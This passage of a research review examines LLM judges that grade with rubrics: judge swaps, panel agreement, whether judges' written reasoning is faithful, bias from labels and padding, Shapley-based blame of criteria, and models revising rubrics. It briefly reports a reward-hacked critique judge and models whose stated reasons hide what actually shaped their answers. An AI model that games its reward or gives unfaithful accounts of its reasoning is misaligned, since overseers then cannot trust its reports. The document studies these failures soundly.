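Such an adjustment works best when the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient. It can't restore the order of pairs of proposals that have swapped places, and it can't help when all the scores are the same. In those cases Zhang and Yang recommend regrading everything with the new judge or not using it at all. They propose running both versions on a small fixed set from the same domain, which takes about 200 calls, to identify the problem.

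Changing the judge can change the scores even when RULERS has locked the rubric, which is a gap in the case for a fixed rubric. Mu and colleagues measured how accurately their judge applied each of 21 propositions, and those measurements would have to be repeated for a new judge. An auditor looking into an old reward needs to know which version of the judge gave it and be able to run that version.

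### Why the findings differ

Asgari and colleagues conclude that the rubric sets the standard and the judge largely applies it. Zhang and Yang find that the standard changes with the judge. Both findings can be right because the judges had different tasks.

The strength of the judge probably matters most. The Claude 5.5 models are recent and capable, while Qwen2.5-7B is small and much older. Mu and colleagues also found that their largest judge applied the same propositions far more accurately than their smallest. However, the Claude and Qwen experiments also differed in subject, and comparing a short report with an inventory may be easier than deciding whether an answer in a long medical conversation meets a physician's criterion. Separating the two explanations would require running a Claude judge on the pairs that Qwen2.5-7B failed, or giving Qwen2.5-7B the security reports.

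The kind of verdict also seems to matter. Asgari and colleagues' judges agreed when the criteria were specific but disagreed when they gave general marks for groundedness or completeness. When the three judges applied the same yes/no criteria to the larger set of reports, they agreed on 97.0% to 98.1% of 4,806 decisions. Kim and colleagues tested only graded scores, and Zhang and Yang only an overall score, so neither result shows how a judge behaves on a yes/no question. Yes/no questions don't guarantee sound verdicts, though, because Qwen2.5-7B was answering them too.

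As a rough guide, a capable judge answering a specific yes/no question, such as one of ReVeR's hard rules or OpenAI's propositions, probably follows the written criteria most of the time. This is less safe to assume for graded qualities such as ReVeR's principles, and least safe for a small judge, whatever kind of question it answers.

Judges used in training often fall in between. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train models to solve mathematics problems, using GPT-OSS-20B to give a yes/no verdict on each criterion and name the reasoning step it concerns. That judge is larger and newer than Qwen2.5-7B but far smaller than the 120-billion-parameter version that Kim and colleagues tested. A small judge is practical because it has to grade every response the policy writes. A developer can't assume that a result obtained with Claude Opus 5.5 also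 holds for a smaller judge.

### When judges agree and are still wrong

Developers often check a judge by running it twice or comparing it with other judges, but neither kind of agreement shows that its verdicts follow the criteria. A judge that always prefers longer answers would be just as consistent between runs. Of all the judges and benchmarks that Kim and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-31B on SummEval had the highest agreement between normal runs, at 97.7%, but it also had the second-largest deficit on that benchmark.

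Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that models may share training data, stylistic habits and feedback from people with similar preferences, so a panel can agree for the same wrong reason. Across five benchmarks, majority votes by panels of 5 to 17 models disagreed with the known labels between 19% and 37% of the time. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong about 23% of the time.

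These figures measure whether the panels picked the right answer, not whether they followed a rubric, and some of the labels are human preferences that reasonable people might dispute. The figures still weaken any argument that judges are correct because they agree, including when the judges are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which all come from the same company. The planted flaws support Asgari and colleagues' result better than that agreement does, because they gave every report a correct answer that did not depend on any judge.

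Accuracy can also mislead when most of the reports in the test set are flawed. The rubric that passed 5.6% of correct reports also caught 98.6% of flawed ones. If nine out of ten reports were flawed, it would be 89% accurate, and a developer might well approve it. On a balanced set it would be 52% accurate, about the same as guessing. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separately how many correct responses pass and how many flawed ones fail.

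A developer can run the same kind of check on each criterion using the counterfactual test described earlier, which pairs responses that differ only in the feature the criterion describes. The developer has to write or check these pairs carefully, because a mistake in a pair looks like a mistake by the judge. Pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as length, would show whether the verdict also depends on features the criterion doesn't mention.

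Ba and colleagues offer a way to choose which verdicts a person should check first when no one has labelled the rewards. Their method estimates the risk of error for each panel decision from how uncertain the judges are, how well each judge's confidence fits the rest of the panel, and how much their answers change with the order of the responses or the wording of the rubric. On MMLU, 6.2% of the decisions in the lowest-risk half were wrong, against 23% overall. On Chatbot Arena, where the labels are people's preferences between two chatbots, 19.5% of the decisions in the lowest-risk half were still wrong.

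## Whether the judge's reasoning shows why it reached its verdict

After choosing a verdict to check, an auditor will usually read the judge's reasoning. Researchers have tested three properties of such reasoning, and it can have any one of them without the others.

The judge's reasoning influences its verdict when changing the reasoning changes the verdict. An investigator can check this with the counterfactual test described earlier, by deleting or replacing the judge's remark that the ibuprofen answer mentions only the leaflet and seeing whether the verdict changes.

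Reasoning is faithful when it states what produced the verdict. If the judge actually marked the answer down for being short, its remark about the leaflet is unfaithful even though it is true.

Reasoning is sound if a competent person would accept it as grounds for the verdict. A pharmacist would probably accept the remark about the leaflet. Citing the response's lack of headings would be unsound, even if the missing headings did cause the verdict.

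A judge's reasoning can influence its verdict without being faithful, meaning that it doesn't show why the judge reached that verdict. For example, a short answer might incline a judge towards "no", and the judge might then write the remark about the leaflet, which might lead it to fail the answer. Deleting the remark would change the verdict, but nobody could learn from the remark that a longer answer would have passed.

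### How far verdicts depend on the reasoning

One way to test whether reasoning influences a judge's verdict is to ask for the verdict without it. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 13 judges twice, once with an explanation before each verdict and once with the verdict alone. They used 650 questions with six answers each, and the judges compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. A pair counts as unstable if the two verdicts contradict each other, for example when the judge prefers whichever answer comes first.

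For the easy pairs, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. For the hard pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. The hard pairs resemble reinforcement learning, where the judge compares several responses from one policy. These are the shares of unstable pairs for eight of the judges:

| Judge | Easy, with reasoning | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with reasoning | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
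| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Without reasoning, 10 of the 13 judges became less stable on the easy pairs, but only 7 did on the hard pairs. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation while the strongest can do without it. The table supports this only loosely. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker judges, became more stable without reasoning, the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed, and GPT-5-Chat became slightly less stable.

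The results show that reasoning influences many verdicts. When Qwen3-30B had to judge without explaining its verdicts, the share of hard pairs on which they were unstable rose by more than half. That is far more than chance would produce, since the standard deviation over ten repeated runs of the same model was about 0.3 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning also influenced its verdicts, but made them less stable. When two answers are nearly equal, a judge that must explain its choice has to find some difference, and the order of the answers may affect which difference it finds.

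The figures are less informative about Gemini-2.5-Pro. Its share of unstable pairs was almost the same in both runs, but many of its individual verdicts might still have changed. The instruction also ruled out only the written explanation, so Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, probably still did so without showing it.

Judges with more unstable pairs tended to make more errors against known preferences (the rank correlation across the 13 judges was 0.89), but a stable judge can still be inaccurate. Human judgments also varied with order when Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of a hard pair to different graduate students. The students contradicted each other 33.2% of the time, more often than Gemini-2.5-Pro contradicted itself.

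Removing the reasoning shows whether it matters, but not whether its content does. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the content, though not in judges, by inserting a sentence into the text that reasoning models write before they answer. Their 50 questions asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and each list had one item that the models included more than 99% of the time.

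The inserted sentence was an instruction to leave that item out, along with a reason. The reason was either absurd, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, or plausible, such as avoiding him because pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name. The model then continued as if it had written the sentence itself. With an absurd reason, DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected item in 26.4% of its answers, Qwen3-235B in 8.1% and Qwen3-8B in 7.8%. With a plausible one, the figures were 43.6%, 7.1% and 13.9%.

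So a sentence in the reasoning can strongly influence the answer. But Hao and colleagues inserted a command, whereas a judge's remark that a response "mentions only the leaflet" is only a consideration. Their questions also had no right answer, which made it easy for the models to comply. In the legal experiment described earlier, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the cited authority, which is closer to changing a judge's stated reason. On one benchmark, the verdict usually stayed the same.

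### Whether the reasoning names the real cause

Researchers have doubted since at least 2023 that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer. Hao and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues, who found that models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias in their reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues, who found that models sometimes ignored their written reasoning when they answered. The models in those studies are now several generations old, so the findings are more a reason to test current judges than evidence about them.

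Hao and colleagues added a test of their own by asking the models, after the list, why they had left the expected item out. These are the shares of replies that gave the inserted reason as the cause:

| Model | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Other replies gave an unrelated explanation, such as that the list favoured scientists who worked mainly in the 20th century, or a variety of fields. The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, because Hao and colleagues defined disclosure strictly and appear to have asked the question about all 30,000 altered responses, including those that had kept the expected item. Those responses had no omission to explain, and DeepSeek-R1 produced many of them.

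These low rates are for explanations that the models gave afterwards. Anyone reading the text before the answer would have found the inserted sentence there. An auditor should therefore read what the judge wrote before its verdict and put little trust in an explanation requested later. But an auditor of a closed judge may see only the explanation in its final message. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their developers do not publish the text of the models' thinking.

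### Misleading labels on summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge two summaries of the same document. In the main experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so they were similar in quality. Two people compared a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

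The judges saw the same pairs under several conditions:

- **No labels.** The judge saw only the document and the two summaries.
- **Source labels.** One label attributed summary 1 to a language model, and another attributed summary 2 to traditional summarising software.
- **Swapped labels.** The two source labels changed places.
- **Placebo.** The summaries carried badges that looked credible but contained no information.
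- **Late correction.** The judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels and then saw the original ones.

Because the summaries did not change, any difference in the verdicts had to come from the labels. The judges chose summary 1 in 46% to 55% of pairs without labels and in 75% to 100% with the source labels. With the placebo badges, four judges chose summary 1 more often, while Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 46% to 23%. After the late correction, the judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time.

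The results for swapped labels are hard to interpret. The judges still chose summary 1 in 75% to 100% of pairs, even though its label had changed. The paper's main text describes the judges as resisting the misleading label, while its appendix describes them as following it. On either reading, their verdicts differed from the ones they gave without labels.

The evidence about the explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues took pairs on which the verdict had stayed the same and measured how far the explanation had moved from the one written without labels. To do this, they converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used this distance:

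distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The distance is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for texts whose vectors point in opposite directions. Tapwal and colleagues report distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. But by this formula, a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be very surprising for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set threshold, which the paper also measures.

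"Rubric or Reasoning" also measured whether the wording of each explanation was closer to a description of the label's favoured side or of the other side. The average score was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.10 or less for the rest. The paper interprets the higher scores as a sign that explanations adapt to labels, but even Mistral-7B's score is weak evidence, because choosing between the two descriptions at random would average 0.5. Neither measure records whether an explanation mentions the label, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

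In a further experiment, closer to the ibuprofen worry about length, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. The share of verdicts favouring that summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, for instance by treating length as "detail". When they rewrote a summary in a more confident tone without changing its facts, the verdicts shifted by similar amounts and 48% to 67% of explanations fitted the new tone.

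An auditor who reads that a summary is "more detailed" would assume it contains more information. That explanation is partly faithful, since it points to the length that swayed the judge, but it describes the length as a merit. The auditor could catch the mistake by checking the summary for the extra detail and finding only repetition.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only summarization and report no confidence intervals or variation between repeated runs. Their measures of explanations also depend on the method used to score the text. They describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations, so a judge could pass all these tests and still give false reasons for its verdicts. All five judges were also small, and the previous section showed that small judges may follow a criterion much less reliably than large ones.

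### Whether a competent person would accept the reasons

Even if a reader can't establish what caused a verdict, they can ask whether the stated reasons are good. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares the reasons of three model judges with those of clinicians. The models graded whether a medical chatbot's answers to patients were complete, using two collections of answers that clinicians had already assessed. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same core omission in only 24.6% of cases and raised entirely different concerns in 30.2%.

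Counting matching verdicts does not reveal this problem. Suppose a clinician and a judge both call an answer about ibuprofen incomplete, the clinician because it lacks the blood-pressure warning and the judge because it gives no dose. Their verdicts would count as a match, but a developer who relied on the judge's reason would add a criterion about the dose, and the policy could go on omitting the warning.

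An incomplete answer may lack several things, so how bad the 24.6% is depends on how often two clinicians would name the same omission. But the judges' verdicts were also poor. Their AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66, and guessing would achieve 0.5. AUC is the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer as less complete than a randomly chosen complete one. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all answers. A model with extra biomedical training did no better than the others.

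General preference judges have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues measured how often judges reached a correct verdict with a flawed critique. The share was 26.1% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. The researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro check whether each judge's critique made the same points as a human critique of the same pair.

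A judge's critique can be sound without matching the human one, since there may be several good reasons to prefer a response. Wang and colleagues therefore labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Comparing only the main arguments of the judge's and human critiques agreed with the hand labels in 45 cases, so a mismatch was usually a real fault.

They also had models assess each critique directly, without a human critique for comparison. Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the hand labels in 36 of the 49 cases, GPT-5-mini in 24 and GPT-4o-mini in 13. The sample is small, but the results are a reason for caution about having one language model audit another's reasoning, because a plausible critique can mislead the second model as easily as it misleads a person.

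Some flawed critiques are true but trivial. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wants to comfort a friend who has lost a job. The judge objected that one message sounded too sombre and preferred the more upbeat one. A human critic wrote that the upbeat message dismissed the friend's feelings. The judge's verdict therefore looks wrong too, although Wang and colleagues present it as correct and fault only the critique.

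### Training judges to give better reasons

Wang and colleagues gave a judge extra reward for writing critiques that resemble a human's, and this had a modest effect on its accuracy. Without the extra reward, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks. With it, the seven scores average 63.4%, although the paper's table lists the average as 64.8%. The judge earned the extra reward only if its verdict was also correct. When the researchers dropped that condition, the average fell to 62.8%, and the critiques stopped improving or got worse later in training.

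The critiques became more specific. On the same validation questions, the judge trained on human critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained only on its verdicts. It used words such as "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. A reader can check a claim such as "the response is unrelated to the question", although a varied vocabulary doesn't prove that the judge's reasons are good.

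A better test is whether someone can use a critique to improve a response. Wang and colleagues had each judge criticise responses, then told Gemini-2.5-Pro to revise them, changing only what the critiques called for. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the revised answers were correct with critiques from the judge trained on human critiques, against 82.3% with the other judge's. The gain was 1.4 points on a set of mathematics problems and half a point on difficult user requests.

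The reward in Li and colleagues' EnGRICH is stricter in one way, because it penalizes the judge more for an incorrect point than for a missing one. That should discourage a judge from listing every plausible fault in the hope of matching a few human points. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded a critique only for the share of human points it covered. This led to reward hacking, so they also counted the share of the critique's points that matched human ones.

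Both methods train for sound critiques, but neither checks whether the critique influences the verdict, so the verdict may still depend on something else. An investigator could test this by replacing a sound critique with an unsound one before the verdict and seeing whether the judge changes its choice. Higher accuracy alone cannot show whether the critique influences the verdict.

### Whether a rubric makes the reasoning easier to check

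A rubric lets the judge attach each claim to one criterion and one verdict, so someone who doubts a claim knows which points in the reward depend on it.

Giving a separate verdict on each criterion should help an investigator test influence, because deleting the remark about the leaflet ought to affect only the verdict on seeking advice. It should also help with soundness, because the clinician and the judge could not name different main omissions if the rubric already listed the blood-pressure warning and the dose as separate criteria. It would help less with faithfulness, since an answer's shortness could still sway the judge on any one criterion.

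The nearest experimental evidence comes from Tapwal and colleagues, who tried two alternatives to the plain prompt. One told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The other, called Proof-Before-Preference, had three steps:

1. The judge wrote notes on each of those four criteria, quoting the passages that supported them, and gave no scores or verdict.
2. The notes became fixed, and the judge scored each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion using only the notes.
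3. The scores were combined into a verdict, and a short justification had to refer to the notes.

The table gives the range across the five judges, with and without the source labels.

| Prompt | Ties, no labels | Ties, with labels | Chose summary 1, no labels | Chose summary 1, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict and explanation | 0% | 0% | 46–55% | 75–100% |
| Four named criteria | 71–84% | 8–22% | 10–21% | 66–92% |
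| Notes fixed before scoring | 82–94% | 83–93% | 3–9% | 4–9% |

Naming the criteria helped the judges rate the nearly equal summaries as ties, but once the labels appeared, most of those ties became choices of summary 1. In the padding test, the judges with named criteria were more easily swayed than those with the plain prompt. Between 48% and 70% of the explanations from the judges with named criteria fitted the padding. A criterion such as completeness may give a judge a way to justify a preference for length.

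The paper describes this version as requiring notes and scores on each criterion before the verdict. But the published prompt only lists the criteria, and its output format puts the verdict before a short explanation. So the judges had a rubric but didn't have to tie their reasons to any particular criterion.

The judges' verdicts were far more stable when their notes were fixed first. When the labels were corrected late, the judges revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% with the plain prompt. In the padding test, only 15% to 26% of explanations fitted the padding. However, nearly all these pairs deserved a tie, and a judge that called every pair a tie would pass the label tests perfectly. The method changed several things at once, including the quotations, the separate steps and the scores for each criterion, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. It also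 can't show whether the method would work as well on responses that differ in quality.

Feng and colleagues offer some support for a fixed rubric. They suspected that a judge's criteria shift from pair to pair, even when the question stays the same, so they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. The share of unstable pairs fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to make the judge's choices a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. With a shared rubric, an auditor has more reason to expect that the standard in one explanation also applied to the next. But the judge wrote the rubric, and it could apply a poor standard just as consistently.

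*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* tested medical judges with rubrics at three levels of detail. The level of detail changed how readily the judges called an answer incomplete, but more detailed rubrics did not make them better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. The highest AUC was 0.66, from GPT-5 Mini with an analytical rubric, which is still too low for sorting patients' answers.

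None of these studies directly tests whether a rubric makes a judge's reasoning more faithful or easier for a person to check. To test this, investigators would give the same judge the same responses with and without a rubric, and require one reason per criterion when it has one. They would change something irrelevant in the responses, such as length, and record which verdicts changed as a result. People who did not know about the change would then read the reasoning and try to identify what caused each verdict. If they did no better with the rubric, it would help them judge whether a reward was right, but they would still need a counterfactual test to find out why the judge gave it.

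## Tracing a wrong reward to a criterion and correcting the rubric

After an auditor finds a wrong reward, someone has to fix the cause. Supporters of the rubric say that developers can find the faulty criterion and rewrite or delete it. Supporters of the judge's reasoning reply that a list of verdicts may identify the faulty criterion without showing what is wrong with it.

### Dividing a failure among the criteria

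When the reward is a weighted sum, it is easy to find the criterion that lowered it. The ibuprofen answer earned 0.7 and lost the other 0.3 on the criterion about a doctor or pharmacist. The search is harder when every criterion must pass, because a response that fails three criteria gets the same reward as a response that fails one. Counting the failure against all three criteria would count that response three times.

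Asgari and colleagues avoid this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. It credits each person with the difference their arrival makes, averaged over every order in which the people could have joined. Here the criteria take the place of the people and join the rubric one at a time, while the judge's verdicts stay fixed.

Suppose an answer to the ibuprofen question gives only the blood-pressure warning. It fails two of the three criteria, those about a doctor or pharmacist and about another painkiller. The answer passes an empty rubric. As criteria are added one at a time, the result changes to "fail" when the first of the two failed criteria is added, and adding the other makes no difference. Each of the two is added before the other in three of the six possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/2. The warning criterion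 gets 0 because adding it never changes the result.

The general rule follows in the same way. Let F be the set of criteria that a response fails, and |F| its size.

1. A criterion outside F never changes the result, so its share is 0.
2. A criterion in F changes the result only if it arrives before every other member of F.
3. In a random order, each member of F is equally likely to arrive first, so each has a share of 1/|F|.

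The shares add up to 1, so each failed response counts once, however many criteria it fails.

To separate useful failures from harmful ones, a developer also needs a label for whether each response should have passed. A criterion's catch credit is the sum of its shares in the bad responses that the rubric failed, and its false-fail blame is the same sum over the good responses that the rubric failed. A criterion makes a unique catch when it is the only one that a bad response fails, so deleting it would let that response pass.

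In this invented example, a pharmacist has labelled five answers to the ibuprofen question.

| Answer | Label | Criteria it fails | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the warning | bad | Doctor or pharmacist; painkiller | 1/2 each of credit |
| Suggests only paracetamol | bad | Warning; doctor or pharmacist | 1/2 each of credit |
| Omits only the warning | bad | Warning | 1 of credit (unique catch) |
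| Omits only the other painkiller | good | Painkiller | 1 of blame |
| Meets all three criteria | good | None | None |

The warning criterion has a credit of 1.5 and a unique catch, so it should stay. The painkiller criterion has a credit of 0.5 and a blame of 1. Deleting it would let the good fourth answer pass. This would lose no catch, because the first answer would still fail for not mentioning a doctor or pharmacist. Deleting the doctor-or-pharmacist criterion instead would also lose no catch, but deleting both would let the first answer pass, so a developer has to recompute the shares after every change.

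A criterion can also receive no credit because no labelled response has the fault it guards against. If all five answers had included the warning, the warning criterion would have received no credit.

The method uses the judge's yes/no verdicts and one label per response. It needs no written reasoning, and in these experiments the judge returned only lists of "Yes" and "No". The method assumes that the verdict on one criterion doesn't depend on which others are in the rubric. When Asgari and colleagues put the same criterion in a shorter or longer checklist, 2.1% to 3.5% of the verdicts changed, about as many as when they repeated the grading.

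The equal split holds only when every criterion must pass. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* sets the reward to the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, so how much one failure lowers the reward depends on the other verdicts. The general Shapley calculation would still apply, but for 12 criteria it requires evaluating 4,096 subsets of the rubric, and the auditor would also need the neural network's estimates for each criterion.

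### What happened when models revised rubrics

After finding the criterion that caused a wrong reward, someone still has to write a better one. One shortcut is to have a model review the rubric. Asgari and colleagues had already found that a rubric's content affects its strictness far more than the choice of judge does, and they tested this shortcut on their cloud-security reports. Claude models reviewed the criteria for ambiguity and gaps over four rounds, without seeing any labels.

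The reviews started from two rubrics, the hand-written one and a model's draft that Opus had corrected. Opus made the correction after seeing 36 reports with their pass/fail labels and the judge's yes/no answers, but no explanations for either. The correction raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to between 80.6% and 83.3%, and the corrected rubric still caught every incorrect report that the draft had caught.

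Without labels, the hand-written rubric got much worse. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1% in two runs with Opus, 5.6% with Haiku, and 63.9% with Sonnet. Most of the drop came from new requirements that were not part of the task, such as recommending a fix. In one published example about cloud storage, after four rounds, every correct report failed three of the nine criteria. These criteria required a recommendation to remove public access, a remark about logging on a second account, and a mention of minor gaps such as missing resource locks. Each criterion had a blame of 1, made up of a third from each of the three correct reports.

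The corrected rubric got worse in a different way. It had an open criterion that required the report to mention every other real weakness in the inventory. To test this kind of criterion, the researchers had added to each inventory a real weakness that neither the people who wrote the rubric nor its reviewers had seen. At first the rubric failed all twelve reports that omitted the added weakness. After Opus's reviews, it failed three of the twelve in one run and one in the other.

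In the storage example, Opus removed the open criterion because its wording seemed to imply weaknesses that did not exist. The added weakness was one of these. Sonnet turned the criterion into a list of expected items, and in several cases Haiku wrote the answer into the question.

Across twelve series of revisions, the models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had made a catch that no other criterion made, and only 2 had been blamed for any false fails. Useful revisions would have mostly removed criteria blamed for false fails and kept those with unique catches. The figure of 78 probably overstates the loss, though, because the researchers traced criteria by similarity of wording, so a heavily reworded criterion can count as deleted. For example, their analysis counts the storage rubric's criterion against invented exposures as deleted, but the final version still prohibits them. The fall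 from twelve catches to one or three is better evidence of harm.

Models also failed to detect the problem when they wrote their own tests. In a separate experiment, a model wrote 72 reports, labeled each with the verdict it intended, and revised the rubric whenever the judge disagreed. The judge agreed on at least 71 of the 72 in every round, but the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 5.6%. The model had written its "good" reports to its own standard, including the unnecessary recommendations.

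The pattern was similar on RAGTruth, where people had marked unsupported statements. Labelled examples raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, and one round of review without labels brought it down to 46.4%.

### Testing each change before accepting it

Restricting the models to deleting or merging criteria prevented the damage on the security reports. On SummEdits, the share of consistent summaries that passed still fell from 78.4% to 70.6%, because merging produced longer criteria. Asgari and colleagues therefore also tried four gates, or rules for accepting or rejecting a proposed revision.

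| Gate | What it does | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Rejects a whole revision if results get worse on labelled reports | Accepted a revision that left those reports unaffected but cut the pass rate of correct reports elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Provenance | Protects criteria that came from people or labels, and blocks new ones that fail more than half of reports | Let in harmful criteria that failed fewer than half |
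| Shapley | Blocks deletion of unique catches, new criteria with any blame, and rewrites that add a false failure or lose a unique catch | Caught only 25% to 50% of the omissions of added weaknesses |
| Shapley and provenance | Applies both sets of rules | Let one rewritten criterion in as if it were new |

The Shapley gate failed for the reason the invented example suggests. Each cloud system had only one report that omitted the added weakness, and the researchers held back a report's label when scoring that report. The remaining labels contained no evidence that the open criterion was useful, so the gate allowed it to be deleted.

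The combined gate kept nine of ten series of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality on systems outside the labelled set. In the tenth, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. On RAGTruth, the gate restored the pass rate of faithful responses to 71.4%, compared with 48.2% without it. On SummEdits, it recovered only about half of the loss, partly because the lessons from the labels were clauses inside longer criteria, and the gate could not protect individual clauses.

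These gates mostly preserve what a rubric already does. The hand-written rubric never caught the omission of an added weakness, either before or after gated revision. All the improvement toward the intended standard came from labelled examples. The evidence is narrow, since the rubric authors, reviewers and judges were all Claude models, and each comparison on the security reports used 24 to 36 correct reports.

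### When judges agree on the wrong reading

Labels are expensive, so developers may prefer to find unclear criteria by checking where several judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying those criteria improves a rubric. Five models from three companies judged a sample of responses on each part of the rubric. For each quality being judged, Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the parts with the most disagreement, up to half of them and at most five. As a control, it rewrote the same number of parts chosen at random from the rest.

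On SummEval, the set of rated summaries, the judges did agree more. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. It was 0.572 with the random rewrites, so choosing the contested parts mattered. But the correlation between the judges' rankings and the experts' went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change well within the margin of error. On HealthBench and on a set of rated conversations, neither kind of agreement changed reliably.

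For example, if five judges using the ibuprofen rubric disagree about whether a leaflet counts as a source of advice, an editor can settle it by adding "a leaflet counts" or "a leaflet does not count". Either sentence will make the judges agree, but their disagreement doesn't show which one the pharmacist would choose. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear wording, then using labels or the original instructions to human raters to decide what it should mean.

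The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have helped the judges understand the edits in the same way. The HealthBench result is weak evidence that clarification fails there, because the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, covering 15% of the test items. Still, on all three datasets the judges agreed with people slightly more after random rewriting than after targeted rewriting, though the differences could be due to chance.

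Edits that keep a criterion's meaning can also shift which responses a judge prefers, according to *When Rubrics Backfire*.

### Freezing the rubric

If small changes in wording can alter the standard, developers have a reason to fix the wording before grading begins, as RULERS does with its locked checklist. Hong and colleagues converted the same human rubrics into checklists three times. Each checklist had 20 items, but the kind of evidence those items required varied widely. For summaries, an average of about 12 items required a quotation from a single sentence, with a standard deviation of about 7. Without the lock, responses could be graded against quite different requirements.

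The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supports its scores with quotations from numbered sentences. A program then checks that each quotation appears in the sentence it cites. This catches invented quotations, but the program can't check whether a real quotation supports the score. A judge could quote the ibuprofen answer's advice about the leaflet exactly and still misapply the criterion. If no short quotation could settle an item, the system lowers its confidence or refers the case to a person.

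In tests with GPT-4o-mini, removing the lock lowered agreement with human scores on all four datasets. Agreement fell from 0.71 to 0.68 on student essays and from 0.61 to 0.55 on short descriptions generated from data. The drop on essays may be due to chance, given the uncertainty in these figures. Reversing the order of the scoring levels or paraphrasing them had little effect on the full system.

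Hong and colleagues warn that a locked rubric may keep the faults of a vague or incomplete original. Locking does make faults easier to trace, because the same wording is applied to many responses and evidence against a criterion accumulates across them. Correcting a fault then requires unlocking the rubric, converting it again and probably refitting the final scores to human scores.

### Whether the criterion was wrong or the judge misread it

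The attribution method assigns blame to a criterion even when the judge is at fault. Suppose two good answers fail the doctor-or-pharmacist criterion, one because it recommends only the leaflet and the other because the judge overlooks "or ask your pharmacist". Each failure adds 1 to the criterion's blame, although rewording the criterion would help only in the first case. Reading the judge's remark on each answer would distinguish the two cases.

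Judges misread criteria in practice. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes judges that overlooked explicit requirements and others that added their own. In one case, an answer met a criterion by describing GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer because it had not called the filter a necessary safeguard. The judge had misread the criterion, so deleting it would have removed a sound requirement.

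The clearest example of what reasoning adds comes from Han and Kim's preliminary tests. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a response made up entirely of such questions. It correctly explained that the response should fail but then recorded the criterion as met, apparently confusing meeting the criterion with meeting the condition for failure. The criterion's meaning was fine, so the likely fix is to ask for the verdict in a less confusing form. GPT-6 Luna made the same error without giving an explanation, so nobody can tell whether the cause was the same.

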